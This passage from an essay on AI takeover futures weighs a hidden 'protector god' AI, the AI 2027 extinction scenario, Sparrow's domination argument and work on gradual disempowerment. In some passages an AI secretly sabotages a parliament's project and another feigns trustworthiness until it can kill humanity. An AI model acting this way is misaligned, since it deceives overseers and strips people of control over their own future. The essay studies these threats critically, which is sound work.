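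The protector god preserves people's feeling of control, but that feeling can be mistaken. Suppose a parliament votes to build a rival superintelligence, and the AI secretly sabotages the project so that it seems to keep failing for technical reasons. The members believe that they govern themselves, but the AI has overruled them on one of the decisions that matter most, and they cannot object because they do not know. However, the AI has to leave many ordinary decisions to people, and allow some preventable suffering, to stay hidden. People might therefore run more of their own lives under the protector god than under the dictator.

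The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, asked the public which of the 12 futures they preferred. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) gives the answers of the first 14,866 people. They were volunteers, and the book had probably attracted many of them, so their favourites are poor evidence of what humanity wants. But they had an advantage over people living in these futures, because no AI had shaped their preferences.

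### Brain scans in a memory bank

An AI could also preserve humanity without keeping anyone alive. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario with two endings. In the worse one, an AI called Consensus-1 runs most of the world by 2029. Most diseases have cures, poverty has ended and people live on a generous income, but their leaders lead in name only. In 2030 the AI finds people an obstacle to its expansion and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and the rest with drones. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". Only these scans and the genomes of Earth's species remain from the earlier world.

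The scenario is fiction, and Kokotajlo and Lifland hope that nothing like it happens. They leave the status of the dead open in a note about the scans: "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably."

A scan that nobody ever runs is at most a record. A researcher might learn from it what a woman remembered and how she spoke, much as scholars learn about Hittite from tablets. It could be a far richer record than a frozen cell, because a sufficiently detailed scan would include her language, skills and memories, none of which are in her genome.

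Running the scan would mean simulating her brain on a computer or rebuilding it in a body. If that produced a conscious person, the scan would have been a means of restoration, like a seed. Philosophers would still disagree about who had come back. Those who think a person continues through memory and character could say that the dead woman woke after a long gap, while those who think a person is a living organism would say that she died in 2030 and somebody new now remembers her life. If the AI ran the same scan twice, the two resulting people would have equal claims to be her but would be different people. Derek Parfit concluded from such cases that identity matters less than we think, and that having a copy carry on could be about as good as surviving.

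Even if Parfit is right, a person in storage has no experiences. A patient under anaesthetic may have none either, and nobody thinks she has died, but her body is still working and she will wake unless something goes wrong. In this scenario, a stored person will wake only if the AI that has just killed her decides to run her scan. Calling her a survivor is therefore partly a prediction that the AI will run it.

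Revival could also be worse than storage. An AI that wanted to study people might wake them to experiment on them. Revived people would also need somewhere to live and others to live with. A scanned mind running alone would remember its culture but have nobody to share it with. Scans of a whole town would have an advantage over cells, because they would include the elders who could teach its children.

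An AI that wanted to keep its options open might therefore do better to leave people alive. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future superintelligence, argues that sparing the biosphere may take fewer resources than destroying it and resurrecting it later. Revived humans would also be less inclined to trust the AI. If the AI is determined to destroy the biosphere anyway, the letter asks it to make sure first that it can restore the Earth. Conservationists similarly protect habitats first and treat seed banks as a back-up.

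### Sparrow's argument against a kind master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow would object to the comfortable world of 2029 even if the killings never followed. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, begins with Minsky's remark and applies Pettit's account of domination to it. His argument has five steps:

1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will.
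2. A powerful party lacks that power only if the people it affects can challenge its decisions and stop it when it fails to convince them.
3. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could defeat any human attempt to stop it.
4. So it could interfere in people's choices at will, however kind it was.
5. So people living under it would not be free.

According to the second step, citizens can be free under a government that taxes and polices them because they can argue with it and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Sparrow takes the third step from the people who worry most about superintelligence. They work so hard to make AI friendly because they doubt that anyone could restrain an unfriendly one.

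Sparrow agrees that AI can help people pursue their own goals by asking what they want and carrying out their decisions. But a superintelligence that listened only because it chose to could also stop, and people would have no way to make it continue.

Sparrow admits that an AI that would never want to act against humanity pushes republican ideas about freedom to their limits. He answers that people are free only if the AI *could not* act against them, perhaps because its design made it incapable of wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Fixing the AI's motives would also be risky, because its idea of people's interests might differ from their own.

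This answer seems weaker than the rest of Sparrow's argument. A slave watches his master's moods because the master may change his mind, and Sparrow expects people to pander to an AI in the same way, as dogs and cats try to please the owners who feed them. But people would not need to flatter an AI if they knew its goodwill was permanent. They might still resent having a superior, though they would have lost much less than the slave has.

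But people could probably never know this about a superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, people trust Consensus-1 more with every week that passes without treachery, while the AI is only waiting until it is sure to win. They could not tell it apart from an AI that was actually benevolent. Sparrow's argument is therefore strong against any AI whose motives people have to take on trust. He says he cannot judge how likely superintelligence is, but concludes that if it is a real possibility, people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

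### Welfare, contracts and the powers people already live under

Someone could accept Sparrow's argument that people would lose their freedom under an AI master and still choose the master, because they might gain something more important. An AI that cured most diseases would save many people from early deaths, which also end their freedom. Sparrow allows that people might sometimes be right to become an AI's pets, as long as they recognise the prospect as a threat. If the only alternative were extinction, most people would probably agree. The choice is much less clear if people could develop the same cures more slowly on their own, especially since the generation that accepted a master would also be accepting it for all its descendants.

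Humans might also be able to bind a superintelligence, which would make the third step of Sparrow's argument false. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, William MacAskill proposes training such systems to be very risk-averse, paying them for their work, and building institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. A cautious AI might prefer secure pay to a takeover that could fail.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models the incentives of an AI that cares nothing for human welfare but wants something people own, such as zinc. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Its payoffs rank as follows:

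S > E > −P

- S is what the AI gains if it steals and nobody punishes it.
- E is what it gains from trade.
- −P is its loss if it steals and people punish it.

The AI will trade rather than steal if it expects people to punish theft. It will expect punishment only if punishing it would leave people better off than putting up with the theft.

Thompson then considers cases in which people have less power. If they cannot punish the AI but can move to a rival one, it will limit its theft to keep them from leaving. If they are trapped, a patient AI will still leave them enough to keep producing, like a dictator who taxes his subjects without ruining them. If the AI has no long-term interest in them, they can threaten to produce only what they need to live on unless it pays in advance. People are worse off in each successive case, but Thompson thinks the worst outcome would require an AI that was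 short-sighted as well as too strong to punish or escape.

Only the case with punishment comes close to freedom in Sparrow's sense. The AI keeps a trapped population alive because those people are productive, much as a farmer keeps a herd. They lose even that protection if the AI can make everything it wants by itself with fewer resources.

Contracts have a similar weakness, because somebody has to enforce them. A favourable Supreme Court ruling did not save the Cherokee from expulsion. Other AIs might enforce a contract with a superintelligence, but people would then depend on those AIs.

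Another reply is that people already live under powers they cannot resist. No one can hold off their own country's army alone, and a few governments could kill much of humanity with nuclear weapons. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that Pettit's ideal is unattainable. Citizens are protected from a powerful state by their ability to resist it together, but a group strong enough to do that could also turn on any one of them. If people are never free in this sense, Sparrow cannot object that a superintelligence would end their freedom.

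Human rulers need the people they rule. Soldiers can refuse to fire and workers can strike, and both have helped to bring down governments. A superintelligence with robots to fight and work for it would not depend on people in this way.

### Survivors without influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose these checks without any AI seizing power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions could keep running with less reason to serve people. Voting and consumer choice would also become less effective. Losses in one area could speed up losses in another, for example if companies grew rich without employing people and used the money to influence politics. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively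 irreversible, and they count that as an existential catastrophe.

Oil states are a partial precedent for people losing their economic importance. Governments that live on oil revenue need little tax from their citizens and are often less answerable to them. But Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. So if people strengthen their institutions before losing their economic importance, those institutions may protect them afterwards, although Norway still needs its citizens in many other ways.

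This kind of future might have no master, because power could be spread across thousands of AI systems and companies with none in charge. Sparrow's argument fits that case poorly, even though people would have as little say as pets. They would be more like birds on farmland than zoo animals. Such birds thrive or decline depending on how well the farmer's methods happen to suit them.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre objects to losing control even to a kind AI. He writes that a superintelligence might or might not treat people well, "but the future would belong to it, not us". He wants governments to limit the computing power available for AI, and developers to build tools that people can control. He leaves open the possibility of more powerful AI benefactors later, but thinks humanity as a whole should choose them deliberately, and only after learning how to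 do so safely.

Such a choice would be much fairer than a takeover, but it would not fully answer Sparrow. People born later would not have made it, and they could reverse it only if the benefactor let them.

### How much a little concern would buy

Researchers disagree about whether an AI would keep people at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on the dangers of AI, argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI would preserve humanity only if that were the best way to get something it wanted. They think this is unlikely for almost any goal. Even an AI that wanted varied advice could design minds that were more diverse than people and needed fewer resources to run. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the opposing case in a comment on Soares's earlier essay *Cosmopolitan values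 don't come free*. People care a little about what weaker creatures want, and he thinks an AI might too. Even slight concern could be enough to save people, because sparing them would take so few of a superintelligence's resources. But Christiano also puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. No superintelligence exists yet, so both sides are largely guessing about what AI systems will care about.

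Soares and Christiano also disagree about what the survivors would get. Soares accepts that people might have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in exactly the right way, but he doubts it would do so in the right way. For example, it might grant people's wishes and let all but the most careful ruin themselves. Christiano is more hopeful that an AI would care about what people actually want, but he still thinks letting AI take over would be irreversible, and probably a mistake even if billions of people did not die.

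If an AI captured all the Sun's energy, about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, a trillionth of it could be a generous allowance for humanity. That would be 3.8 × 10^14 watts, or roughly 19 times as much power as humanity uses now. But the Earth receives about 450 trillionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that set aside only one trillionth could keep everyone alive in artificial surroundings but could not leave the Earth in natural sunlight. An AI might therefore keep humans in a comfortable zoo if it cared about them slightly, and leave them the Earth as a reserve only if it cared much more.

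An AI that had some use for people might also change them. At the end of *AI 2027*, the AI has killed humanity but keeps bioengineered creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves". They sit in something like an office, read reports of what the AI is doing and approve of everything, which satisfies some of the drives that the AI has inherited. They may be safe and content, and they might even pass Nussbaum's test, because captivity has shaped them to suit their surroundings, as it did the docile laboratory rats. Anyone who objects would have to compare them with the humans they replaced, who were able to disapprove of what the AI did.
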